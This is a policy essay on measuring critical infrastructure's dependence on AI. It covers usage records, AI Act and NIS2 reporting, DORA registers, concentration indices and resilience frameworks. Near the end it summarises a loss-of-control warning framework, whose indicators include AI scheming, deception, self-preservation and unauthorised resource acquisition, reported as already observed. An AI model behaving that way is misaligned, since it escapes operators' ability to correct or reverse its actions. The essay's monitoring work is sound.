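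Industry codes would fix some of the problems in the developers' reports, because electricity and water supply have their own codes. But the codes would have to describe the final user. If a host used the paying customer's code, the pump assistant would still count as software.

Linking records matters because volume and downtime reveal little about dependence on their own. If electricity companies normally send a host 50,000 requests an hour and the host fails for three hours, these two records together show that about 150,000 requests went unanswered. A regulator could then check the companies' own records for the same period. If repairs and switching continued at the usual pace, the fallback worked, at least for three hours. If a backlog built up, its size would be a rough measure of the service lost.

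Governments could begin by asking companies to volunteer data, but Stein and colleagues warn that this data would over-represent companies on good terms with the government. Governments could also make reporting compulsory. A 2017 law already allows Britain's statistics office to require businesses to answer certain surveys, and the EU's AI Act includes some reporting duties. Monitoring also needs funding, and its quality can be poor when industry pays for it.

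The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* names "critical overreliance" as one of four priorities for its Societal Resilience team, and gives energy grids, supply chains and telecoms networks as examples. The team plans to map where people use advanced AI, including unapproved uses, then study which systems are most vulnerable, build ways to track the risks and test remedies.

In a call for research, the AI Security Institute describes two ways infrastructure companies can rely too much on AI. They may act on incorrect outputs or be unprepared when a system suddenly becomes unavailable. Usage records are better suited to the second problem, because a log shows when a model stopped answering but not whether its answers were right. The Institute also asks how much reliance is acceptable, which request counts cannot settle because it depends on how easily an operator could replace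 the model and how critical the task is.

The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for research on critical infrastructure and other societal systems, a modest total of at most £4 million. The institute's study of agent tools covered payments in detail, but for energy it reported little more than a count of 199 tools.

### Privacy, secrecy and models that run on site

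Chat logs can contain personal data, and an operator's logs may also include fault reports or network diagrams. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate logs, or using techniques that analyse them without exposing the contents. They also note that most of the data they want are totals with no personal information. This addresses the privacy concern for request volumes and downtime, but less fully for the logs themselves. They accept that relying on consent biases the sample. The sample would probably miss the riskiest use, since an engineer who has pasted a confidential report into a public chatbot is unlikely to donate that conversation.

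Companies may also object that competitors could use figures by sector to find customers. Stein and colleagues reply that limited publication could help competition. Companies could instead report to a regulator in confidence, but full confidentiality has caused problems in other industries, where commercial interests conflicted with public safety. For infrastructure, a compromise seems feasible. A regulator needs to know when most water companies in a region rely on one model, and it could publish that fact without revealing any supplier's sales.

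Security is a harder problem. An attacker with a list of which model each water company uses would know which supplier to break into. Stein and colleagues raise a similar concern about data on incidents and misuse, and call for coordinated sharing. Publishing only totals would protect individual operators, but officials couldn't tell from totals which operators would fail together. Some officials would therefore need the named records, which would give attackers a reason to target those officials' systems. Tight access rules can reduce this risk but not remove it.

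Developers of open-weight models release the files needed to run them, so an operator can run one on its own computers, where no outside company sees the requests. Stein and colleagues argue that a host often still has records, because many users run these models on rented cloud servers. This is less reassuring for infrastructure than for most industries, because CISA advises operators to ask vendors about on-site products. If an operator runs its control-room AI on site but leaves its office chatbots in the cloud, outsiders can't see its most critical use of AI. Hosts' figures could then show AI use at utilities levelling off while AI was taking over more control-room work.

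Stein likewise expects that model providers don't monitor the highest-stakes uses of agents. When AI runs on site, the operator may hold the only logs, so an authority would have to get them from the operator.

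## What registers and incident reports require

Operators have little reason to share the logs of AI that runs on their own computers, but a law can compel them to. Governments already require companies to supply two kinds of information that could help measure dependence: registers, which list the systems or contracts in use, and incident reports, which describe failures.

An imagined event makes it easier to compare these laws. A water company pays for a cloud service that recommends chemical doses. A storm muddies the river, and the service recommends half the chlorine the water needs because its supplier changed the model a week earlier. A worker finds the figure odd, tests a sample and sets the right dose by hand, so nobody drinks unsafe water. An authority measuring dependence would want to know about this event because it reveals a fault that may affect all the supplier's other customers,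 and because it is direct evidence that this company's fallback worked.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI "safety components" in road traffic, the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and critical digital infrastructure. According to *Recital 55* of the Act, they are high-risk because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

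The recital defines safety components as systems that protect people or infrastructure but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A data centre, for example, can run without its fire alarm. A register built on this definition could therefore leave out the AI that infrastructure depends on most. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the Commission's draft guidelines on the category as a "narrow gateway".

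In July 2026 the EU revised its definition of a safety component in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The revised definition excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or user assistance, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever else it does. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, determines the system's intended purpose.

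The dosing service could be classified either way. Its supplier might sell it as a way to save chemicals, which is optimisation, but too little chlorine can make people ill. The supplier could argue that a wrong recommendation endangers nobody while a trained person checks every dose. The classification would then depend on the water company's fallback, which the supplier can't observe and which may weaken after the sale.

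Suppliers can also exempt a system from a high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for these systems, but Parliament and the member states refused, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Suppliers must still enter them in an EU database, using a shortened form.

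Article 49 of the Act requires high-risk infrastructure systems to be registered at national level instead of in the EU database. It also exempts public bodies from registering their own use of these systems, although they must register their use in most other high-risk areas. The national registers will therefore list products but not the operators that use them. If forty water companies in one country buy the same dosing service, the register could contain one entry and no figure for how many people drink the water.

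These duties do not yet apply. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the high-risk rules for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that one standard for high-risk systems is finished and the rest are still in development.

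Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An operator that installed its AI years ago and has built its staffing around it may therefore be among the last to appear in the data.

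The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
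- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. "Irreversible" is particularly hard to apply to infrastructure, because operators eventually restore almost every service. Read literally, the term might exclude a two-day blackout that harmed nobody.

The corrected chlorine dose would not count either. According to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance treats misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions. But a malfunction becomes a serious incident only if one of the four outcomes follows.

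If the wrong dose had cut off the water supply, the supplier would have two days to report it, rather than the 15 days allowed for most incidents. But the draft guidance could remove that duty. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as infrastructure under the EU's cyber-security directive, NIS2, AI Act reports would cover only violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Companies would not have to report the same event twice, but the most relevant incidents would go to authorities whose forms were not designed to identify AI.

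Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports could help when many operators share a model, but the provider would first have to learn that an operator, such as a water company, had used it.

### Cyber-security laws

NIS2 applies to medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and drinking water. After a significant incident, an operator must send a national authority or emergency response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The reports must give the likely root cause, which might mention AI, but the directive does not require operators to say whether AI was involved. To count AI-related incidents, an official would have to read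 the reports one by one and trust that each operator had recognised the AI in its equipment.

An incident is significant under NIS2 if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage. A cautious water company might report the dosing error because it could have caused harm. Most companies would probably treat it as a near miss, which NIS2 allows them to report voluntarily.

Britain has older rules of the same kind, and in November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend them. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, objected in written evidence to Parliament on the bill that the criteria for a reportable incident cover effects such as the number of users, the duration and the area affected, but not whether machine learning was involved. If a model failed in an unfamiliar way at one operator,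 officials would file it as an ordinary disruption and might not warn other operators using the same model.

The group proposed that unfamiliar failures involving autonomous or adaptive machine learning should count towards an incident's significance even if someone prevented the harm, and that reports should describe the AI's part in any incident. The first change would probably make the chlorine error reportable the first time it happened. Because it covers only failure modes new to the sector, it would do less to capture later dosing errors, which matter as much as the first for measuring dependence.

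PauseAI UK also argued that the bill did not require operators to have a fallback, and that an operator without one has a reason to keep using a compromised AI system. The group's wider aims give it an interest in stressing the dangers, but anyone can check its points about the criteria and the lack of a fallback requirement against the bill's text.

Australia comes closer to keeping a register of operators. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (SOCI) requires those responsible for many kinds of critical asset to tell the government who owns and operates each asset and what area it serves, and to report changes within 30 days. The register is not public. Operators must also report cyber incidents, within 12 hours if the impact on the service is significant and within 72 hours if it is smaller.

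SOCI defines a cyber incident by unauthorised access, modification or impairment. Harmful advice from an authorised AI service after a routine update does not fit that definition. The law would apply if a hacker had altered the dosing model. Officials could use the register to find what area the water company serves, but it has no entry for the AI used for dosing.

### Technology contracts in finance

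The most useful compulsory registers are those that banks, insurers and payment companies keep under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Since January 2025, the act has required every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. National supervisors collect the registers each year and pass them to the EU's financial authorities.

For services that support critical or important functions, firms must record how hard the supplier would be to replace, on a four-step scale from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable". They also record whether they have an exit plan, what would happen if the service stopped, and which subcontractors support it. Thousands of firms provide this information about fallback in a common format.

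The register has no separate category for AI. Firms choose from 19 types of service, including data analysis, software licensing and three kinds of cloud service. If a bank runs its fraud checks on a language model rented through a cloud company, the entry may look the same as one for file storage. An official could search for the names of known AI developers, but would miss models built into other companies' software. Adding a yes-or-no field for AI would be a small change to a form that firms already complete.

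The EU authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system, and they supervise those suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Google and Microsoft supply models through their clouds, so the list covers some AI without identifying it.

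The British Treasury has a similar power to designate "critical third parties", whose failure could threaten confidence in the financial system. Designated companies must report incidents to the regulators and to the firms they serve. By January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had designated no companies. In July, *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) still described the designation of major AI and cloud providers as something commentators expected.

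Shelby, a researcher at Oxford, explains why rules on AI and rules on continuity produce such different data. The AI Act addresses whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. Financial resilience rules assume that systems fail and require firms to show that important services would continue. A bank could therefore have an accurate, carefully supervised model that meets every requirement of the AI Act and still have no way to operate if the supplier withdrew it.

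Resilience rules can also miss failures in which a service keeps running but makes worse decisions. British firms set an "impact tolerance", the longest or largest disruption to a service that they could accept. Shelby gives the example of a credit model whose customers gradually change. The model answers every application on time while its decisions get worse, so it never breaches a tolerance measured in hours of downtime. The dosing service failed in the same way, remaining available throughout the storm.

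### US state laws on AI developers

California and New York have passed laws that require incident reports about AI itself. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

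These laws identify AI clearly, but neither requires operators such as water companies to report, and developers can report only what they learn about. California's definition focuses on extreme events, such as injury caused by loss of control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a dosing system built on small models like those at the Hwaseong water plant would fall far below the threshold.

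The table compares the main duties and applies each to the chlorine error, assuming the water company operates in that law's jurisdiction.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | When | Can officials pick out AI? | Would it record the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, registration | Provider, to a national register | Before sale, from December 2027 | Yes, but not which operators use it | No, though it might list the product |
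| AI Act, incidents | Provider, to a national authority | Within 2 to 15 days | Yes | No, because no harm followed |
| NIS2 | Operator, to a national authority or response team | From 24 hours to one month | Only if the operator mentions it | Probably only as a voluntary report |
| SOCI (Australia) | Operator, to the government | 12 or 72 hours; 30 days for register changes | No separate entry | No, because nobody gained unauthorised access |
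| DORA register | Financial firm, to its supervisor | Every year | Only by supplier or description | No, because it covers finance |
| UK critical third parties | Designated supplier, to regulators and client firms | When an incident occurs | Only if the supplier describes it | No, because it covers finance |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developer, to the emergency office | Usually within 15 days | Yes | No |

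### Reporting errors that people catch

Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, compared US incident regimes for nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biological research, and found that they include near misses or early signs of harm. He proposes a similar compulsory regime for advanced AI. Before release, a developer would write a structured argument that its system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. The developer would then have to report, within 24 hours, any event that weakened a claim in that argument.

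Ortega's approach replaces the vague word "serious" with a written standard, but his regime covers developers and extreme threats. An infrastructure version could start from the operator's safety limits. A water company would state the lowest safe chlorine dose for given conditions and report any AI recommendation to go below it, whether or not staff followed the recommendation.

Without a limit like this, there would be far too many reports. A system that recalculates one dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 recommendations a year. If staff adjusted only 1% of them, one process at one plant would generate more than 1,000 reports a year, mostly about trivial differences.

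The number of corrections would also be hard to interpret. A fall from 40 a year to five might mean that the model had improved, or that staff had stopped checking. Regulators could tell which by having someone independently test a sample of recommendations. Reports of caught errors would be most valuable for finding shared faults. If ten water companies corrected doses recommended by the same supplier's model in the same week, their reports would reveal a common cause before it hurt anyone.

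### Voluntary standards and dependency inventories

Voluntary guidance covers much of what the compulsory regimes leave out, but companies usually keep the results to themselves. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, have contingency plans for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers, and be able to switch off a system that performs badly.

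The US Department of Homeland Security adapted the four functions of NIST's framework for infrastructure owners and operators in 2024. In 2026, NIST published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would apply the general framework to that setting.

The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies on AI in operational technology is more specific to physical plant. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail.

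None of these documents sets a common metric for dependence. The NIST framework lets organisations choose measures that suit their risks, and CISA's guidance lets operators set their own thresholds for returning to manual control. One water company might track how far the recommended dose is from the laboratory result, while another tracks hours of downtime. Both could follow the guidance, and a regulator still couldn't tell which depended more on AI. DORA's four-step scale for rating how easily a supplier can be replaced is the closest to a shared measure, but it relies on each firm's judgement and isn't specific to AI.

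Thapa and colleagues also find that existing frameworks give infrastructure operators limited guidance, for example on models that a vendor controls. The defences they recommend include dependency mapping and an AI bill of materials, which lists the components behind an AI product. Their account of the AI supply chain includes training data, model weights, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and the channels that deliver updates.

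Shelby's method starts instead from the service. A firm maps which of its services use AI, then sorts each dependency by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it. The firm also sets tolerances for wrong output as well as downtime, writes down its fallback, and adds up its exposure to each provider. Shelby wrote the method for financial firms but intends it to work under any regulator.

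A useful inventory would need both kinds of information, because a bill of materials shows what an operator shares with others and a service map shows what it would lose. For the dosing service, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Service affected | Drinking water for 300,000 people |
| What the AI does | Recommends chlorine and coagulant doses |
| Who acts on it | Shift operator, who can override it |
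| Supplier, model and version | Named vendor; outside developer's model, updated 3 June |
| Where it runs | One cloud region |
| Limit for wrong output | Any dose below the plant's safe minimum |
| Fallback | Laboratory test and dosing table, 40 minutes per change |
| Last full shift without the AI | 14 February |

The last two lines are more useful for judging dependence than the rest of the entry, and an operator can fill them in without help from its suppliers. The line on the model is harder to keep accurate because some vendors change models without telling their customers, so the water company's entry could have been out of date on the night of the storm. A contract that requires notice of updates would help, but a small utility may have little power to demand one from a large vendor.

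Inventories could also become a formality if operators spend effort listing tools that don't matter, such as spelling checkers. Shelby proposes starting from essential services and asking what each would lose without AI. This keeps the list short and includes older machine learning that managers may not think of as AI.

### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

Another way to get better data would be to treat the suppliers as infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include model developers, data centres, AI chip makers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

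The group bases its argument on four criteria that CISA proposed in 2021: a sector should share common functions, its disruption should be debilitating, existing arrangements should fail to manage its risks, and designation should bring real benefits. To show that disruption would be debilitating, the group points to the use of AI in government, defence, finance and energy, and to the small number of companies whose models support these uses. On existing arrangements, it argues that federal frameworks were not designed with threats such as poisoned training data in mind. Designation would give the sector a lead agency and channels for sharing information about threats.

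SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a group's proposal that CISA lead on cyber security. It notes that choosing a lead agency could start a bureaucratic contest, because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, and that the sector's unusual nature could create new coordination problems.

A new sector could also duplicate existing work, because the United States already treats information technology and communications as critical sectors, and these include much of the cloud computing behind AI. Its boundaries would be hard to draw, since the group's definition covers power lines and generators built for AI data centres, which might also fall under the energy sector. Heavy use of AI by government staff does not show that a disruption would be debilitating if they could go back to working without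 it.

Supporters have a good answer to the objection about duplication, because a faulty model is a different problem from a failed data centre. The EU's NIS2 directive covers cloud and data-centre companies, and Britain declared data centres critical national infrastructure in 2024, but neither step covered AI developers for the models they make. Those rules might have applied if the dosing service's data centre had lost power, but they would not have applied to a faulty model update that left the data centre running normally.

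Designation is easier to justify as a way to protect AI companies from attack than as a way to measure dependence. A map of the sector's assets would show where models run and who owns them, but not which water companies use them or how long those companies could manage without them. US designation mainly brings coordination, and the group itself asks Congress for further powers to set security standards. A lead agency could still ask AI companies which infrastructure operators they supply and compare the answers with the operators' inventories.

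## Structural indicators of dependence

Structural indicators can show whether a whole sector is becoming easier to disrupt, which registers and incident reports cannot, provided an authority measures them repeatedly over several years. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, use wildfires to explain the idea. Analysts can't predict where lightning will strike, but they can track the drought that lets a fire spread, because it develops over several seasons. Similarly, operators in an infrastructure sector could come to rely on the same AI suppliers and lose manual skills for years before anything fails.

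The data sources that Lawrence and colleagues recommend for AI are mostly incident trackers, along with an index of AI companies' safety efforts. These sources do not measure how much anyone relies on AI.

### What financial authorities measure

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) contains the most developed official set of indicators. In early 2025 the Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, mostly by surveying financial firms. Fewer than half collected it every year and none more often, which is slow given how fast downloads of agent tools have grown.

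The authorities also defined AI in different ways, and firms that buy a model and modify it don't classify it consistently, with some reporting it as third-party and others as internal.

The Board divides its indicators into direct and proxy ones. A direct indicator measures the thing itself, such as the share of firms' AI applications that come from outside suppliers. A proxy indicator stands in for something that authorities can't easily observe. The Board's proxies for adoption include AI patents, AI-related jobs and spending on technology. Proxies can mislead. Among the largest US banks, AI's share of patent applications levelled off over the three years before the report, while a Census Bureau survey showed lenders' use of AI rising sharply in 2025. Patents record invention, so they can miss a bank that makes heavy use of AI developed elsewhere. Job advertisements would also miss a water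 company that buys its AI from a vendor and hires no specialists.

Authorities have made the most progress in monitoring reliance on outside suppliers. Even there, the Board found that few assess how critical an AI service is, and it saw little evidence that authorities examine in depth how easily firms could replace one.

They have made less progress on market correlations, which arise when many firms' models react alike and prices move together. The Board states that direct indicators of this risk, such as a measure of how AI models interact or the results of stress tests, are not available. It suggests proxies, such as the number of firms using each popular model, and mentions early academic work that used ChatGPT outages to study trading. The Board's statement covers only financial markets, but a grid could face a similar problem if many battery owners' trading models responded to a price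 signal in the same way at the same moment. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

Britain's financial regulators have some of the richest public data. In their 2024 survey, third parties had implemented 33% of AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, and firms rated about 16% of those third-party uses as highly material. Multiplying 33% by 16% suggests that about 5% of all AI uses were both third-party and highly material. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the regulators' fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), found third-party AI in 53% of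 high-materiality systems. The 33% and 53% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all AI uses and the second is a share of high-materiality systems only.

Firms' limited knowledge of these systems is more worrying. Only 24% said they understood them in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and nobody checked their answers independently.

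In June 2026 the Board consulted on 12 sound practices for financial firms, covering topics such as supply-chain concentration and business continuity, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). These practices would improve how firms manage AI, but they would not give authorities measurements to add up across a sector.

### Five indicators for power and water

The Board wrote its indicators for banks and insurers, so a power or water regulator would have to adapt them. The table shows one way to do so. Criticality, concentration and substitutability come from the Board's list for outside suppliers, and autonomy comes from its list for model risk. The table adds remaining fallback because the Board has no indicator for how long a firm could operate without its AI.

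| Indicator | Definition | Measure for power | Measure for water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | How much service would stop, and how soon, if the AI failed and nothing took its place | Customers on the lines that AI helps to manage; minutes until a line overloads | People whose water AI helps to treat; hours until the storage tanks are empty |
| Concentration | How far operators rely on the same few suppliers, at a stated layer | Share of customers behind each vendor, model and cloud region | Share of treated water behind each vendor, model and cloud region |
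| Substitutability | How quickly and at what cost an operator could replace the AI service | Months to install and test another forecasting or dispatch tool | Months to install another dosing tool and tune it to the local river |
| Autonomy | Share of decisions that the AI carries out without a person's approval | Share of switching instructions sent directly to equipment | Share of dose changes made without an operator |
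| Remaining fallback | Share of normal service that people and older systems can maintain, and for how long | Demand met in a drill with the AI off | Safe water produced in a drill with the AI off |

The Board defines a critical AI service as one whose failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet legal duties. It considers a service less critical if the firm has a ready substitute. Power and water regulators would do better to rate criticality as if no substitute or fallback existed, since they would otherwise count the same spare capacity twice. A model that sets chlorine doses for 300,000 people would then score high, particularly if the plant's tanks held only eight hours of treated water. The score would be close to zero for a model that schedules meter readings, even if the company used it for every customer.

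Authorities that assess criticality tend to rely on firms' own judgements. In infrastructure, a regulator can check some of these judgements using physical quantities that don't depend on what the company believes about its AI. For example, dividing a tank's volume by the rate at which people draw water gives the hours of supply available.

Substitutability and fallback are easy to confuse. Fallback keeps the service going during a failure, while substitutability determines how long the operator must wait for a replacement AI system. Suppose a water company could dose chemicals by hand for three weeks before its staff were exhausted, but would need 26 weeks to install and test a replacement. If its vendor went bankrupt, the company would face a gap of 23 weeks between the end of manual dosing and the start of the new system, which an assessor could identify only by measuring both.

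To measure substitutability, the Board suggests estimating switching time and cost, counting competing suppliers, and using public rankings of models by price and performance. The rankings would help a utility least, because they don't cover connecting a new model to pumps and sensors and testing it in different seasons, which is much of the work of switching. The Board also notes that firms can reduce their reliance on a supplier by storing open-weight models on their own hardware. A flaw in the model would still affect every operator that had downloaded it.

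Counting human approvals is not enough to measure an AI system's autonomy. A dispatcher who approves 300 recommendations in a 12-hour shift has, on average, less than two and a half minutes for each, even with no other duties. The dispatcher formally approves every decision but may be checking very few of the recommendations. A regulator could test this in a simulator by mixing in some plainly wrong recommendations and counting how many the staff reject.

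Fallback is the hardest of the five to measure from documents. Operators' existing inventories and registers could supply the number of trained staff and the date of the last drill, but only a drill shows how much service those staff can maintain. The result also holds only for the conditions tested. If a water plant produces 90% of its usual output without AI during one dry-weather shift, the operator still does not know how much it could produce in a flood.

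### Concentration depends on the layer

Analysts often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. It ranges from close to zero, when there are hundreds of tiny suppliers, to 10,000 (100²), when one supplier has the whole market.

Suppose ten utilities buy AI dispatch tools from five vendors, with two utilities to each vendor. Every vendor has a 20% share:

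*5 × 20² = 2,000*

Now suppose four of the vendors built their tools on the same underlying model and the fifth used another. Eight utilities run on the first model and two on the second:

*80² + 20² = 6,800*

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. That number is five for the vendors and about 1.5 for the models. A regulator who read only the utilities' contracts would find five separate suppliers, even though one faulty model update could reach eight of the ten utilities. If all five vendors also rented servers in the same cloud region, the cloud layer would score 10,000.

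Squaring the shares makes the index proportional to the variance in the share of utilities affected each year, provided that models fail independently and with equal probability. If each model has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, an average of 1% of utilities are affected each year, however they are divided among models. But with ten separate models, the chance that eight or more utilities fail in the same year is practically zero, while with eight utilities on one model, it is 1%. The true risk may be higher than the index implies, since separate models don't always fail independently.

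The index also depends on how the utilities are weighted. If the two utilities on the less common model served 60% of all customers, the index weighted by customers would be 60² + 40², or 5,200. The score would be lower, but a failure of the model used by only two utilities would affect more customers than a failure of the more common one.

The Board describes five layers in the supply of generative AI: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It considers the market for specialised chips the most concentrated. Data on the other layers are less complete. In the British surveys, the three AI model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of mentions in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud suppliers had about three-quarters of cloud use in 2024, and in 2026 three suppliers held 79% of the cloud and computing relationships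 that firms reported, according to 凤凰网.

The same top-three share can produce very different index values. If three suppliers split the 79% equally, the index would be about 2,100, but if one of them held nearly all of it, the index could exceed 6,000. The two cases call for different responses, so regulators should collect each supplier's share. These figures also count all relationships equally, so a bank that rents one server counts as much as one that runs its payments in the cloud.

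The index also leaves out operators that don't use AI. If the ten utilities were the only AI users among a hundred, the model layer would still score 6,800, although a failure would not affect the other 90. An analyst who calculated the index for one function at a time could also miss shared dependence, such as when one water company uses a model for dosing and another uses the same model to schedule repairs. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, research from the European Central Bank in November 2026 found that shared AI can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

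The lowest score is not always the best. The Board warns that a firm with too many suppliers can end up with systems too complex to manage well. A small water company with five AI vendors and two engineers might be safer with one vendor and a dosing table its staff know how to use.

### A country's capacity to cope

Even a complete set of supplier indicators would leave out much of what determines the harm from a failure, such as the state of emergency services. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to assess a whole country, adapted from research on resilience to disasters. They sort indicators under three headings:

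- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm.
- Coping capacity covers the resources that help it respond and recover immediately after a shock.
- Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium and long term.

In the water sector, automatic dosing would increase vulnerability, staff who can set doses by hand would increase coping capacity, and a law requiring regular drills would increase adaptive capacity.

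Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response. They decided this would be too difficult to measure, and accept that their definition can overlap with coping capacity. Hospital beds, for example, appear under vulnerability, although they also help a country recover from an attack. For AI dependence, the stricter definition would be worth the added difficulty of measurement, because it separates the work that AI does from the fallback that could replace it.

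A trial of the framework on Australia used public data about two types of attack carried out with the help of advanced AI: cyber, and chemical or biological. The trial did not cover dependence on AI, though over-reliance and loss of skills were suggested as later additions. There was no attempt at an overall score. The clearest findings were areas for improvement, including medical stockpiles, screening of orders for dangerous materials and the government's own cyber security.

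The trial also showed that two measures of the same thing can differ widely. An international index placed Australia in its top tier for cyber security, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Some proxies were also imprecise. For example, Gandhi and colleagues estimated the supply of cyber-security professionals from the number of Australian developers on GitHub (1.8 million), many of whom presumably do other work.

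### Applying the framework to a company

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (August 2026) extended the framework to AI agents and applied it to companies instead of countries. They reasoned that a company that supplies agents affects how well everyone else can withstand the agents' failures. They based 16 indicators on expert recommendations for managing the risks of agents. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142 that fitted an indicator.

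| Capacity | Indicators | Findings for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reach, autonomy, describing agents as workers, limits on use | Plans to progress from assistants to "digital workers"; many high-risk uses lead to internal review and not to a ban |
| Coping | Rapid intervention, logging, human oversight by level of risk, repair of errors | Strong logging; unclear which risks always require a person; no commitment to compensate people harmed |
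| Adaptive | Agent identity, incident disclosure, rewards for finding faults, risk thresholds, capability tests, outside testing | Strong on identity and capability tests; little incident disclosure; no evidence of a reward scheme specific to agents |
| Transformative (part of adaptive) | Defensive AI tools, controls for customers | Both well covered |

Coverage was strongest where resilience matched Microsoft's product strategy, as with the security software it sells, and weaker where a commitment could cost the company money or expose it to blame. Simons and colleagues suspect other companies with similar incentives would show the same pattern, but they studied only Microsoft.

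For infrastructure, the most important result may be that the documents contained little concrete information about where customers use Microsoft's agents in safety-critical work. According to the documents, 80% of the 500 largest US companies use agents, but that figure does not show whether any of those agents operate infrastructure such as substations.

The number of matching passages was also a poor guide to a company's commitments. Risk thresholds had the most matches, 25, yet Microsoft's rules allow further review and safeguards for models in its highest risk category instead of ruling out their release. Error repair had 15, but the documents mostly used "remediation" in its cyber-security sense rather than to mean redress for people harmed by an agent. Simons and colleagues could not verify whether Microsoft carries out the measures it describes, so they treat their results as a description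 of what it discloses.

### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies to AI the method that intelligence agencies have long used to watch for early signs of an attack. Loss of control here means that an AI system exceeds its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent or reverse the results. The Institute distinguishes potential indicators, behaviours that would in theory signal trouble, from indications, documented cases of those behaviours. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The Institute reports that each has already appeared in experiments, research or real use.

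A scale from 0 to 5 then rates how serious the evidence is. A regulator could build a similar scale for dependence, which this one was not designed to measure. The right-hand column is an illustration for a water sector.

| Level | Loss of control | Possible version for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed | Every plant maintains full service in drills without AI |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Some plants lose service in drills |
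| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree | AI failures interrupt service at single plants |
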